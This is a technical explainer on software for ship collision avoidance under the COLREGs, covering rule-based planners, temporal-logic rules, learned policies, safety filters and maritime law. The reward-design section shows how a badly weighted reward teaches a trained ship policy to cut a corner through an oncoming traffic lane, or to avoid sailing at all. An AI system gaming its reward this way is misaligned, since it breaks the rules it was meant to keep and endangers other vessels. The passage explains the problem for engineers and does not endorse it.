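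The program constructs a velocity obstacle for each ship whose CPA and TCPA fall below the limits, and enlarges it to allow for errors in the other ship's measured position and velocity. It then uses the COLREGs to choose the left or right edge of the obstacle, and rules out every velocity on the wrong side of a straight line along that edge. It picks the remaining velocity closest to the one the ship would have used without traffic. Because all the boundaries are straight lines, choosing this velocity is a convex quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. The program represents shallow water as a set of circles, which it treats as stationary obstacles.

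In a simulated head-on meeting near a shoal, with both ships at 10 metres per second, the closest distance was 552 metres. With one ship ahead, another crossing from starboard and three shoals, it was 597 metres. The program recalculated the velocity ten times a second, taking at most 6 milliseconds each time.

Calculation speed is therefore no obstacle to a method of this kind, but two simulated encounters are much weaker evidence that it is safe. Its rules fix the side on which to pass but set no minimum size for the turn. Because it chooses the velocity closest to the original one, it favours small changes, whereas Rule 8 calls for changes that the other ship can readily see. In two sample shoals, the circles covered 30 to 33 per cent more area than the shallow water, or 23 to 25 per cent more with a finer grid, and in a narrow approach that extra area might be the channel. When no velocity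 satisfies every limit, the program orders the ship to stop, which is not always a safe fallback for a cargo ship.

### A give-way duty in temporal logic

A CPA limit describes a single moment, but the duty to give way extends over time. The ship must turn, do so soon enough, and end up clear. Temporal logic is a notation for statements of this kind, about what must be true and when. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, used it to write a small rulebook for two power-driven ships. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, adapted the give-way rules. With their figures filled in, in seconds, and the names shortened, the rule for a crossing is

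**G**[0, 1200] ( *crossing* ⇒ ( **F**[60, 135] *turned* ∧ **F**[60, 210] ¬*obstacle* ) ).

- **G**[0, 1200] means "always". The statement in brackets must hold at every step of a 20-minute simulation.
- *crossing* is true if a crossing encounter begins and then lasts for 60 seconds. The other ship must be in the right sector, point in the right range of directions and be on a collision course.
- ⇒ means "if, then". If no crossing arises, the ship satisfies the rule automatically.
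- **F**[60, 135] means "at some time between 60 and 135 seconds from now".
- *turned* is true if the ship has altered course by at least 20 degrees to starboard.
- ∧ means "and".
- ¬ means "not", and *obstacle* is true if the ship's velocity lies in the velocity obstacle and the danger is less than 420 seconds away. The ship must therefore be off the collision course at some time between 60 and 210 seconds after the encounter began.

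A computer can check a recorded or simulated voyage against this formula without further interpretation. Signal temporal logic, which Müller and colleagues use, also lets it calculate the margin by which the ship passed or failed. For example, a turn of 25 degrees exceeds the requirement by 5 degrees, which the program converts into about six seconds of turning at the ship's maximum rate. Developers can use these margins to look for near-failures or to train a policy to follow the formula. *Staying on Spec* (2026) applies temporal-logic monitoring to the COLREGs as a case study, using a real-time method that could let a ship check its compliance while it sails.

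The formula is exact, but its numbers may still be wrong. In the worked crossing, with a domain large enough to matter, the 420-second limit would keep the rule from applying until the ships were about 2.6 miles apart. Own ship could then complete its 20-degree turn as late as four and a half minutes before the CPA and still satisfy the turning requirement. Many masters would not call that ample time. Krasowski and Althoff chose the parameters from general knowledge of open-sea navigation, and another expert could choose different values for the same formula.

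The rulebook also ranks the duties. The emergency rule comes first, the three give-way rules share second place, and the duty to stand on comes last. The rulebook covers only encounters between two ships, because with three the COLREGs can require a ship to hold its course for one neighbour and turn for another.

### How a master mariner explained the rules to programmers

The MAXCMAS project (Machine Executable Collision Regulations for Marine Autonomous Systems) started from seamanship instead of logic. Its partners were Rolls-Royce, Atlas Elektronik UK, Lloyd's Register, Queen's University Belfast and Warsash Maritime Academy, and the British government provided part of the funding. *Codifying Good Seamanship into Machine Executable Rules* (Salter, 2018) describes the work from the point of view of the master mariner who had to explain the COLREGs to the scientists, though Salter wondered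 at first whether it would be easier to teach the seafarer the science.

Salter first sorted the rules by visibility, then drew the sea around a ship as coloured sectors: yellow ahead for head-on meetings, green to starboard and red to port for crossings, and white astern for overtaking. Tables listed the rule for each combination of sectors. Further tables covered fog and special ships, such as those not under command.

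The diagram is simple, but its sector boundaries are dangerous. Salter describes two ships on nearly parallel, slowly converging courses. The one in front may regard the other as overtaking, while the one behind regards itself as crossing with the right to stand on. Each expects the other to give way. Something very similar happened in 1970, when neither the Pacific Glory nor the Allegro gave way until about a minute before they collided. Software can measure the angle more precisely than an officer, but two programs with slightly different measurements can still place the same encounter in different sectors.

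The project made the CPA and TCPA limits adjustable by type of ship, visibility and encounter. To show why, Salter compared a 35.5-metre ferry at 22 knots with a 215-metre bulk carrier at 16 knots. If each needs about five ship lengths to turn through 90 degrees in an emergency, the ferry covers that distance in 16 seconds and the bulk carrier in about two minutes and ten seconds. The bulk carrier therefore has to begin its manoeuvre sooner.

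The team found it much harder to agree on which rule should prevail when several apply. They discussed a priority table at length, printed in the paper as the "Contentious Priority Table", but mariners interpreted it in different ways and Salter doubted that one table could suit them all. Salter then tried a more practical approach, sending colleagues pictures of particular encounters, including some the algorithm had handled badly. They wrote down what they would do, saw the collected replies and worked towards an agreed plan that the programmers could use to revise the logic.

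MAXCMAS went through more than 300 assessed encounters in simulators at Warsash. They included re-creations of historical accidents and meetings with several ships at once and with ships steered by people in neighbouring simulators. Human navigators tended to turn earlier than the program. Salter answered that a higher TCPA setting would remove the difference, which is true, but somebody still has to know that the setting is wrong. Salter doesn't report how many encounters went well, so the trials are better evidence for the method of questioning mariners and revising the code than for the safety of the resulting program.

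### Ample time and safe distance

The COLREGs contain several phrases that a person can apply but a program cannot. The table compares some figures that programmers and seafarers have used for these phrases. The passing distances come from a standard handbook, as quoted in *Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS Ethical Issues in Vessel Manoeuvring* (He, 2024).

| Phrase | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
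| "Ample time" | TCPA of at least 12 minutes for a 200-metre ship | Salter, on what most mariners do |
| "Ample time" | Look-ahead of 7 minutes | Müller and colleagues |
| "Safe distance" | 2 nautical miles on the high seas, 1 in restricted waters | He |
| "Safe distance" | 552 metres, or 0.3 nautical miles | Closest pass in the simulations of Patil and colleagues |
| "Readily apparent" | Turn of 20 degrees | Müller and colleagues |
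| "Nearly reciprocal courses" (head-on) | Within 5 degrees, or within 15 | Patil and colleagues and earlier studies |

The largest figure for distance is more than six times the smallest. Some of the difference is reasonable, since a small ship in a simulator can safely pass closer than a tanker in the open ocean. But when a planner's pass at 552 metres is counted as collision-free, the standard for safe distance is the one its programmers chose, and perhaps no one else would consider that distance safe.

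A regulator could end the disagreement by fixing the numbers, but a distance that suits the ocean would be impossible to keep in many ports. He notes that mariners usually regard a channel two miles wide as narrow, so two ships inside one can hardly keep a mile apart. A program with a fixed 1-mile domain would find no acceptable manoeuvre there and might stop in the fairway. The practical alternative is a table of settings for different waters, ships and visibility, as in MAXCMAS. The programmer then has to decide where one kind of water ends and the next begins, and ships from different suppliers may have different settings when they meet.

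Many methods leave out the harder provisions. Of the 48 methods that Burmeister and Constapel surveyed, 34 fully addressed head-on meetings and 34 fully addressed crossings, but only ten fully addressed the visible manoeuvre that Rule 8 requires. Three did the same for fog, two for narrow channels and one for traffic separation schemes, the marked lanes in busy waters. None dealt with safe speed. The survey covers work from 2015 to 2020, and newer methods have filled some of these gaps. Even so, a claim that software complies with the COLREGs is of little use unless the supplier lists the rules the software covers.

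### The stand-on vessel's "may"

Rule 17 lets the stand-on vessel act before it has to, and a master can choose whether to use that permission. In any given situation a program must either turn the ship or hold its course, so the programmer has to replace "may" with a definite instruction.

When the other ship fails to give way, MAXCMAS waits for half the set time limit, then makes a large turn or stops. With a limit of 12 minutes, the stand-on vessel in the crossing example would act at six minutes, when the ships are 2.4 miles apart. The rule is clear and easy to test, but it uses elapsed time as proof that the other ship will not act. An officer on the bridge might already have seen that ship begin to turn, or heard on the radio that its steering had failed.

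Krasowski and Althoff omit the stand-on vessel's permission to act early but keep its obligation to act in an emergency. In their system, the stand-on vessel holds its course and speed until its role changes or an emergency arises. To detect an emergency, the program calculates every position the other ship could reach within a set time, given limits on its speed and acceleration. If the stand-on vessel's present course runs through any of those positions, it must act. It turns through 90 degrees if the other ship is coming almost straight at it from ahead. It accelerates if the other ship is approaching from nearly astern and speeding up would take it clear. Otherwise, it steers for a point behind the other ship's stern.

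The test uses cautious assumptions about what the other ship might do, which suits an emergency, but it also removes the stage at which a careful master might make an early, moderate turn. Krasowski and Althoff acknowledge that the COLREGs do not define how to minimise the risk of collision in an emergency, so they could not write a formal specification for it or prove that their emergency manoeuvres achieve it. Their guarantee therefore covers the ordinary duties but is weakest when a collision is close.

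### Rule 2 and good seamanship

Rule 2 is harder to turn into decision rules because it refers to practice and circumstances outside the text. Salter describes the ordinary practice of seamen as a question of fact that depends on everything relevant at the time. He asked masters, officers, pilots, lawyers and officials what they would do if a small vessel blocked a large ship in a narrow channel, and their answers ranged from anchoring to deliberately running aground. He writes that six masters given the same scenario can produce seven views. A programmer who asks what good seamanship requires may therefore get several incompatible answers.

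One approach is to write down which rules take precedence. Verma, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, arrange the COLREGs in tiers, drawing on court decisions and the legal principle that a specific rule prevails over a general one. The top tier is imminent danger under Rule 2(b), followed by the special status of certain ships, visibility, narrow channels and traffic lanes, and then ordinary encounters. They write the conditions as short logical clauses, such as that a crossing exists if there is a risk of collision and the encounter is neither overtaking nor head-on. The system records each clause it uses so that an investigator can follow the reasoning behind a manoeuvre.

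In one of the three worked scenarios, own ship has to give way to a tanker on its starboard side, but there is a shoal to starboard and a fishing vessel to port. The duty to the fishing vessel ranks higher, so own ship can't turn to port, and the shoal prevents a large turn to starboard. Own ship slows down substantially, turns slightly to starboard and lets the tanker cross ahead. Most masters would probably accept that answer. The printed clauses establish which duty prevails, but not how much to slow down, because they contain no speeds or angles. They also give no conditions for the top tier. Rule 2(b) appears there and permits any proportionate action in imminent danger, which is close to what the regulation already provides.

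*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guideline that leaves some duties unranked. Its example is a ship that must hold its course for a vessel overtaking it and also turn for one crossing from starboard. The COLREGs put avoiding a collision above both duties but do not rank the two against each other. The guideline does the same, and leaves any further ranking to regulators or manufacturers. The paper proves that adding a ranking can only narrow the set of lawful outcomes. By contrast, a planner that combines all its aims into one weighted score may behave quite differently if a single weight changes.

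Tests of the method covered seven simulated encounters with two to four ships. Every breach of a rule could be traced either to a conflicting duty that ranked higher or was unranked, or to the lack of any compliant manoeuvre. This is a useful standard for an audit. But each ship chose a complete track from a fixed list before the encounter began, so the tests did not include the surprises that Rule 2 is meant to cover.

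### Judging beforehand

Norton Rose Fulbright makes a general argument against relying on written rules. A master facing conflicting duties decides at the time, with the ships in view, whereas a programmer must decide "pre-event", for encounters nobody has yet seen. A court decides afterwards, with help from nautical assessors, and its standard of good seamanship depends on the facts. No redrafting could give a conclusive meaning to "the special circumstances of the case". Even if the COLREGs were clear and complete, the firm argues, the best action would sometimes be to break them, and designers cannot identify all such situations in advance.

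Norton Rose Fulbright's example is the 2015 collision between the Ever Smart and the Alexandra I off Jebel Ali. The Ever Smart was leaving a narrow channel while the Alexandra I waited outside for a pilot, drifting at one or two knots on a course that varied between 81 and 127 degrees. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal held that this was not a sufficiently defined course for the crossing rule to apply. The firm asks how a program should apply that ruling, and whether three knots or a variation between 90 and 110 degrees would have been enough. Neither court gave a figure, and the two ships' experienced masters had not understood their duties.

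The argument is right about unforeseen circumstances but overstates the contrast with a manned ship. Masters also decide some things beforehand, for example in their standing orders, and a written rule uses facts from the time of the encounter, such as the other ship's course and speed. But the programmer decides in advance which facts the rule will use, and the harbour tests with fires showed that positions and speeds alone are not always enough.

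Defenders of written rules reply that people can inspect and correct such rules. The Ever Smart case also supports this reply. In 2021, after Norton Rose Fulbright had written, the UK Supreme Court reversed the lower courts and held that the crossing rule does not depend on the give-way vessel keeping a steady course. A programmer who had coded the earlier judgment could have found the steady-course condition and removed it from every ship that used it. A learned policy might not contain the condition in any one place where a programmer could find it.

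The clauses of Verma and colleagues show how written rules can be inspected before an accident. One clause gives a ship constrained by its draught, meaning one too deep to leave the channel, the same priority as a fishing or sailing vessel. In one of their scenarios, such a ship therefore keeps its course and speed while a ferry crossing from its starboard side gives way. But Rule 18 only requires other vessels to avoid impeding the deep ship, which must still follow the ordinary rules under Rule 8(f) once there is a risk of collision. Similarly, fishing vessels in narrow channels must not impede other ships, but they do not lose their right of way as a result. A maritime lawyer could object to the clause after reading it for a few minutes, and the programmers could change it before any ship used it.

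Salter adds that an algorithm has no fatigue or "emotional baggage", and should follow its rules all the time instead of most of the time. This consistency is an advantage when the rules are right, but it also means that every ship running a wrong rule will make the same mistake until somebody notices.

Correcting a rule also helps only later ships, not the one already in trouble, and inspection cannot remove that limit. The Supreme Court ruled six years after the collision. In an encounter that no one has described, a written system can call a human if there is time, or enter a fallback state. Norton Rose Fulbright conclude that ships will also need machine learning, so that software can learn behaviour that programmers cannot specify, and that this will work only with enough data, particularly from collisions and near misses.

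## Learning the decision rules from experience

Developers can train a policy on recorded voyages, which is called imitation learning, or on scored attempts in a simulator, which is called reinforcement learning. In both cases, the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values.

Recorded voyages show what crews did but not most of their reasons. A simulator can produce any number of dangerous encounters, but a ship trained in one can learn bad habits if the rule for scoring its actions is badly written.

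### Imitating recorded voyages

AIS recordings provide plenty of examples to learn from. In *JaxNaviSim*, Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026) used about 141 million AIS records from more than 30,000 vessels in the Singapore Strait during 2024. They cut the records into passages through eight busy areas, each ending where the ship anchored or left the area. They then trained a network to predict the real ship's next movement every ten seconds, given its destination, its recent movements and those of the ten nearest vessels within a nautical mile.

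The team trained the networks on passages from January to September and tested them on passages from October to December. In each test, a network steered a large cargo ship or tanker among the recorded traffic. In the four anchorage areas, ships steered using the better of two imitation methods reached their destination in 78 to 93 per cent of passages but struck another vessel in 20 to 45 per cent. In the worst area, the median closest distance to another hull was 8.5 metres, compared with 76 metres for the real ships.

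The recorded vessels could not react to the network's ship, so some of these collisions might not have happened in practice. But most vessels in an anchorage are stationary, and the results for one area imply that about five in six of the collisions there were with ships at anchor.

A more likely cause is that small errors accumulate. A ship moving at 5 knots with a constant one-degree steering error is 54 metres off its track after 20 minutes, which would use up most of a 76-metre clearance. Real crews rarely get into such positions, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and the network's next action is likely to be worse.

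For the same reason, similarity to recorded tracks is a poor test of a policy. One method in the comparison predicted the whole passage at the start and then followed that prediction. It had the lowest average tracking error, 17 metres against 23 for the imitation network, but reached the destination in only 53 per cent of passages.

### What ship tracks leave out

An AIS report gives a ship's position, course, speed, heading and status, such as "at anchor". Separate messages give its type and dimensions. The officer who made the decision knew much more than this, and a network without that extra information may learn the wrong rule from the track.

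| Missing from the track | What a network may wrongly learn |
|---|---|
| Wind and current | To point the ship away from its route for no reason |
| Visibility | To use clear-weather habits in fog |
| Intended route | To treat a diversion as the original destination |
| Radio conversations | To pass on the unusual side without an agreement |
| Boats without transmitters | To swerve around empty water |
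| Whether the action was lawful | To copy breaches of the rules |

Developers can fill some of these gaps from other sources. Pham and colleagues took surface currents from an ocean model, and policies given this information stayed closer to the recorded tracks. Weather archives could supply wind and, less reliably, fog. The intended route is harder to recover. Pham and colleagues treated each ship's final position as its goal, which is reasonable for most passages but wrong when the destination changed on the way.

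Some vessels are missing from the data. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, say the weaknesses of AIS include false signals and crews switching it off. Radar would show many of the missing boats, but few public archives include radar recordings from the bridge.

The records also have gaps. In the Singapore data, records are about three minutes apart, and the simulator joins them with straight lines. A ship at 12 knots covers about 1,100 metres in three minutes, so a short, sharp turn may disappear or look like a gentle one. A network trained on such data could learn to make the small, gradual changes that Rule 8 discourages.

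Even a complete track would not show whether the crew acted lawfully. *The rise of digitalisation and automation in the shipping industry* (MacKinnon, Weber and Lundh, 2023) describes a simulator experiment in which a ship called Alpha, with land to starboard, was overtaking Charlie while Bravo approached from 12 nautical miles ahead. Most participants passed Charlie on its port side, apparently relying on Bravo to turn to starboard and leave them room. The head-on rule would require Alpha to turn to starboard, but arguably it does not yet apply at 12 miles, or good seamanship justified keeping away from the shore. A network that copied Alpha's track would learn to pass on that side without learning that the manoeuvre depended on Bravo.

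The participants also wrote down their plans before each exercise. They followed the plan in 57 per cent of cases, adjusted it moderately in 31 per cent and replaced it in 12 per cent. A track shows only the final manoeuvre, so a network trained on tracks cannot learn why an officer changed the plan.

Selecting good examples does not solve the problem. *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (2026) cites an earlier network that learned collision avoidance from successful encounters. Selecting successes reduces the risk of copying mistakes, but it also removes near misses from which the network might learn how to recover. It also leaves in decisions that crews made under commercial pressure, since most of those end without an accident.

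### State, action, reward and policy

Reinforcement learning avoids some of these gaps because the developers know everything about the simulated world. It has four basic elements.

- The **state** is the situation at one moment, such as the positions, courses and speeds of all ships. The policy usually receives only part of it, called the observation.
- The **action** is what the policy can order, such as a new heading or a change of speed.
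- The **reward** is the number of points the ship gains or loses after each action.
- The **policy** maps each observation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action.

At first the policy acts more or less at random. After a batch of simulated voyages, the training program raises the probability of actions that led to more points than expected and lowers the probability of the others, then runs another batch. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training method, limits how far the policy can change in each round, so one lucky batch does not distort it.

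The policy aims for the most points over the whole voyage, not at the next step. Most programs give later points less weight. In the study by Müller and colleagues, the weight falls by 1 per cent with each 15-second step, so points that arrive 20 minutes later count for 45 per cent of their full value.

A typical reward for one step is

r = a(d₀ − d₁) − bT − wB − cC.

Here d₀ and d₁ are the distances to the destination before and after the step, T is the time taken, B is the number of rule breaches, and C is 1 if the ship collides and 0 otherwise. The developers choose the weights a, b, w and c. Rewards used in practice often add a bonus for arrival and penalties for passing too close or using the rudder too much.

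### How a bad weight teaches a ship to cut a corner

Suppose a one-way traffic lane runs 3 miles north and then 4 miles east to the destination. The straight line to the destination is 5 miles long, but it crosses the lane for oncoming ships. At 12 knots, the lawful route takes 35 minutes and the short cut takes 25.

The developers award 10 points for each mile of progress and deduct 1 point for each minute, 5 for a breach and 1,000 for a collision. In the simulator, one voyage in 10,000 on the lawful route ends in a collision, compared with one in 1,000 on the short cut. The average scores without discounting are as follows.

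| Term | Lawful route | Short cut |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | +50 | +50 |
| Time | −35 | −25 |
| Rule breach | 0 | −5 |
| Collision risk | −0.1 | −1 |
| Total | 14.9 | 19.0 |

The policy will learn to take the short cut, even though it breaks a rule every time and makes a collision ten times as likely. The software is working correctly, because the developers have in effect treated a breach as equal to five minutes' delay. The lawful route scores higher only if the penalty for a breach exceeds 9.1 points.

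A very large penalty causes a different problem, because the policy may learn not to sail. Suppose the penalty is 2,000 points and the ship accidentally breaches the rules on one in 20 voyages along the lawful route. The average score for that route falls to about −85, which is worse than the −35 a ship scores by staying where it is for 35 minutes.

Real training shows a similar imbalance. Pham and colleagues trained their imitation network further by reinforcement learning, with a reward that included arrival, clearance and collisions. In the four anchorage areas, the share of passages that reached the destination rose by 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points, but the collision rate changed by at most 1.4 points. Penalizing collisions therefore doesn't guarantee that training will reduce them.

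### Training on the encounters that go wrong

Random simulated encounters often teach a policy little about the collision rules, because the ships pass clear and neither has to give way. To find more useful encounters, Müller and colleagues used falsification, a search for cases in which a system breaks its specification. Their specification was their temporal-logic version of the give-way rules. Each round of training has four steps.

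1. The program sets up 16 new situations on the open sea, each with two ships and a destination for the ship being trained.
2. In each situation, a search program varies the other ship's steering and speed up to 320 times. It first tries to create an encounter in which a give-way rule applies, and then tries to make the policy break that rule.
3. The other ship has to meet its own obligations. If it is the stand-on vessel, for example, it must hold its course and speed, so the search cannot blame the policy for the other ship's misconduct.
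4. The new scenarios join a pool of 1,024, replacing the oldest, and the policy trains on random selections from the pool.

The search targets the current version of the policy, so the scenarios change as the policy improves. The team trained ten policies with each of three search methods and compared them with ten trained on random encounters. They tested all the policies on 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 difficult ones from the searches.

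| Result | Random training | Falsification training |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the rule when it applied, random encounters | 78% | 89–90% |
| Obeyed the rule when it applied, difficult encounters | 36% | 72–73% |
| Reached the destination, random encounters | 75% | 44–47% |

The improvement in random encounters is good evidence for the method, especially because the team had tuned the training settings to suit the random-training policies. The larger improvement in difficult encounters is less convincing, because those encounters came from the same pools used to train the falsification policies. Even the best group broke the rule in about one in ten of the random encounters where it applied.

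The results also show that a compliance figure can mislead. If encounters in which no give-way rule applied count as successes, all the policies score between 95 and 97 per cent, and the difference between them almost disappears. A supplier should therefore state how often a give-way rule applied.

However, fewer ships reached their destinations under the new policies. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between obeying the rules and reaching the goal, and the ships did make larger turns in crossings and overtaking. The time limit may have exaggerated the drop in arrivals. A typical 10-kilometre trip takes almost 17 of the available 20 minutes at the highest speed the reward allows without a penalty, so a simulated ship that makes a wide detour may run out of time, whereas a real ship would arrive late.

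Some failures resembled the short cut in the worked example. In one cluster, the ship did not attempt to manoeuvre and continued towards its goal despite the risk of a collision. This happened less often after falsification training, but it still occurred.

### From the simulator to the water

A policy that works in a simulator may fail on a real ship, which drifts and responds late to orders. In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation and then used it, without further training, to steer a 17-ton unmanned vessel.

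The simulator calculates the forces from the hull, propeller and rudder instead of assuming the ship turns at once. The policy receives a series of recent observations and an overhead picture drawn from the chart, AIS and radar, and chooses one of 18 headings. During training, the developers varied the current and added small errors to the measurements and commands so the policy would not depend on perfect conditions.

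The team tested the policy on two simulated maps, each 2 kilometres square, with three fixed and three moving obstacles. The table compares the policy with two other learned policies and a conventional controller based on velocity obstacles.

| Method | Success near a coast | Success entering a port |
|---|---|---|
| Sim2Sea | 93% | 90% |
| Reward with a term for the COLREGs | 83% | 77% |
| Reward with a term for velocity obstacles | 77% | 47% |
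| Conventional controller | 70% | 67% |

Each percentage comes from only 30 test voyages, ten for each of three training runs, so 93 per cent is 28 successes and 83 per cent is 25. A difference of three voyages could be due to chance, but the gap between 90 and 47 per cent probably is not.

In the sea trials, the vessel ran at a fixed 10 knots with an operator on board. The coastline and fixed obstacles existed only on the computer's map, while AIS supplied the positions of real ships nearby. The full policy reached its goals smoothly and without a collision. A version trained without the random variations kept swinging from side to side. Another version, given only the current observation and no history, steered erratically and registered collisions.

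The trials are good evidence that training with varied conditions and a memory of recent movement helps a policy handle a real vessel, but weaker evidence about cargo ships. The test vessel had two water jets and a top speed of 32 knots, and a loaded ship thousands of times heavier would respond much more slowly. The policy could not slow the vessel down, although slowing down is sometimes the best way to avoid a collision. Its reward also contained no term for the COLREGs, so a voyage could count as successful even if the vessel broke them.

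### Written limits on a learned choice

Sim2Sea combines a written check with a learned policy. The check calculates which of the 18 headings would lead to a collision within a short time, for example five control steps. It sets the probability of those headings to zero, so the policy cannot choose them. According to Cui and colleagues, this roughly halved the training needed.

The check has to suit the ship. The test vessel received one command a second, so at 10 knots it would travel about 26 metres in five steps. That distance may be enough for a small boat, but it is much less than the length of most cargo ships. The check also assumes that the vessel moves straight along its new heading, which helps to explain why it did not prevent the version without a memory from failing. The published formula gives no result if all 18 headings are unsafe, so a designer has to add a rule for that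 case.

Pham and colleagues instead apply their filter to the output of a finished policy. At each step, the filter predicts where nearby vessels will be if they keep their course and speed. If the policy's proposed movements would make two hulls overlap, the filter checks a small set of turns and speed reductions and picks the safe one that makes the most progress. If none is safe, it picks the one with the largest predicted clearance. The table gives the results for the imitation network in the four anchorage areas.

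| Area | Arrived, no filter | Arrived, with filter | Collided, no filter | Collided, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEW | 89.4% | 89.6% | 20.4% | 1.1% |
| AESPA | 93.1% | 92.6% | 45.1% | 3.4% |
| AEPBC | 89.8% | 90.6% | 27.8% | 1.9% |
| AWW | 77.7% | 81.5% | 25.4% | 2.3% |

The filter prevented more than nine in ten collisions with almost no loss of arrivals. Further training in the same study did not achieve this. Even with the filter, there was still at least one collision in every hundred passages, far too many for a real port. In the AESPA area, the median clearance rose from 8.5 to 31.6 metres, which was still less than half of what the real crews kept.

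The filter also needs accurate positions. When the researchers added independent errors of 10 metres or more to the positions at each step, the filter no longer reduced collisions. Liu and colleagues give the resolution of AIS positions as about 10 metres. Real satellite positioning errors often persist from one second to the next, so the effect at sea may be smaller. A supplier should still test the filter with the ship's own sensors.

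Neither filter checks whether a manoeuvre is lawful, so both could allow a stand-on vessel to turn to port towards the water that a late give-way vessel is about to enter. Krasowski and Althoff's system, by contrast, restricts a learned policy to actions that satisfy their formal give-way and stand-on rules. A complete filter would need both kinds of check, and would also have to account for the depth of water and the limits of the ship's engine and rudder. Building it would bring back the difficulties of writing rules, but the written rules would only have to exclude bad choices, and the learned policy could find a good one.

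### Language models and camera pictures

Vision-language models may recognise hazards, such as a diver's flag, that are absent from any archive of tracks.

In the harbour tests by Christensen and colleagues, the best models described the hazard and a sensible response well, scoring 0.87 out of 1. Choosing an exact path was harder. The best model picked a path that human raters considered acceptable in 68 per cent of the 40 scenes, and one of their preferred paths in 48 per cent. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 45 per cent and preferred in 38 per cent. With only 40 scenes, the uncertainty ranges overlap.

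The models recognised fires easily but often missed small or distant objects. Sixty-four per cent of the answers about diver's flags fell into the worst quarter of all answers, compared with 1 per cent of those about fires. In the five live runs, a person triggered the alert and the model took about 30 seconds to choose. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well be faster and more accurate.

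*World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (Buchholz, Carlucho and Petillot, 2026) divides the work differently, using a language model to turn a mission written in ordinary words into a series of actions for a small surface or underwater vehicle. The language model cannot determine how long each action should last or whether the vehicle will drift into something, so a world model (a neural network that predicts how the vehicle will move) calculates the duration. For surface vehicles, a vision-language model also finds obstacles in satellite images and charts, and it identified navigable water with 96 per cent accuracy.

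That accuracy may be enough for a first draft of a route, but it would be dangerous as the only check on the depth ahead, because the 4 per cent of errors might include a rock on the route.

### What a policy could take over from the master

The case for a learned policy is strongest for the timing and size of ordinary manoeuvres, which depend on traffic, weather and the ship's handling in ways that a table of thresholds captures poorly. MacKinnon and colleagues thought that software might learn suitable CPA and TCPA settings from enough voyage data, but warned that ships trained on different data could end up with different settings for "ample time". A designer could let a policy choose settings within fixed written limits, so that it might act earlier in heavy traffic but never later than the limits allow.

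Rare emergencies are harder to learn because the data contain few examples. Falsification can generate more, but only of events that the simulator includes and that can be checked against a specification. The search by Müller and colleagues could find a crossing that the policy handled badly, but not a diver or a fire. Like their formal rules, it covered only two ships at a time. Vision-language models cover some of the remaining cases, but they make mistakes with small flags, so a human should still receive the alert.

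Neither kind of training is a good way to teach a policy when to depart from a rule. A recorded breach looks much the same whether the master was avoiding immediate danger or saving fuel. In a simulator, a reward that penalises every breach equally teaches the policy to depart from a rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty, as in the short cut. Developers could waive the penalty for justified departures, but they would then have to specify which departures are justified, which Rule 2 does not do. They could instead ask experienced masters to judge simulated departures and train the policy on their answers. The policy would then reflect the masters' disagreements, but the developers would know whose judgement it had learned.

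A learned policy also makes it hard to meet the principle of explainable software in section 10.4 of IMO's MASS Code. Zhang and colleagues point out that the many connected values in a neural network make its decisions hard for operators and nearby crews to understand or predict, and that accountability is weaker when the responsible operator cannot explain what the system did. They recommend that a system display its decision, the reasons for it and the alternatives.

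A hybrid can meet part of this requirement. Its log can record that the filter rejected the policy's proposed turn to port because of a shoal, but not why the policy proposed that turn. A vision-language model can give a reason in plain words, but that reason may not be what led to the choice. Christensen and colleagues found models that had not recognised the hazard but still gave sensible-sounding advice to slow down and keep clear. An investigator should therefore compare the explanation with the camera picture.

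In 2023, MacKinnon and colleagues forecast that a general AI with even a remote chance of navigating a ship in highly autonomous traffic was "decades, if not centuries, away", partly because AI had succeeded in games such as chess and Go by learning to beat an opponent, whereas safety at sea requires a good outcome for everyone. But developers can choose a different goal, and they trained the ship policies described here by rewarding them for arriving without a collision.

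The forecast already looks much too pessimistic. Within three years, general-purpose models were choosing manoeuvres for a real vessel in a harbour, and a policy trained only in simulation was steering another among real ships. The Zhi Fei's container voyage also suggests that a cargo ship can complete a routine passage without general AI. The harbour and sea trials of learned systems used small vessels with a person ready to take over, so it is still uncertain how long it will take to put such a system in charge of a large cargo ship, but there is now little reason to expect it to take centuries.

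## Ranking life, the environment, the ship and its cargo

Sometimes every manoeuvre open to a ship risks harm, and the harms are of different kinds. One course might endanger two people in a small boat, while another might run the ship onto a reef and spill its fuel. A master weighs these risks on the spot, but developers must set a program's priorities before the voyage, either explicitly or through the penalties in a training reward, where they are harder to find. The law sets some of these priorities, but not all that a program needs.

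### What the law ranks

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, limits the oil a ship may discharge. Regulation 4 of its Annex I lifts those limits if the discharge is necessary to save life or to secure the safety of a ship. For example, if a tanker runs onto a sandbank, its master may pump oil into the sea to refloat the ship before a storm arrives. The regulation thus ranks the safety of the ship, as well as life, above clean water. It sets no maximum for such a discharge, and the only test is necessity.

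The same regulation makes an exception for oil that leaks after damage, provided the crew take all reasonable precautions to limit the leak. The exception does not apply if the owner or master intended the damage, or acted recklessly and knew that damage would probably follow.

The duty to rescue people in distress ranks their lives above the ship's schedule and cargo. Article 98 of UNCLOS makes an exception when a rescue would seriously endanger either the ship or the people on it, but does not specify how to measure that danger.

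SOLAS regulation 34-1 does not rank life and the environment, so if they conflict, it protects whichever decision the master's professional judgement supports.

Under the rule of general average, if the master deliberately sacrifices some property to save the rest, everyone with property at stake later shares the loss in proportion to the value of their property. Suppose a ship is worth $40 million and its cargo $60 million, and the master jettisons $2 million of containers to keep the ship afloat. The shipowner bears $0.8 million of the loss and the cargo owners $1.2 million. Software can therefore aim for the smallest total loss without favouring the ship or the cargo.

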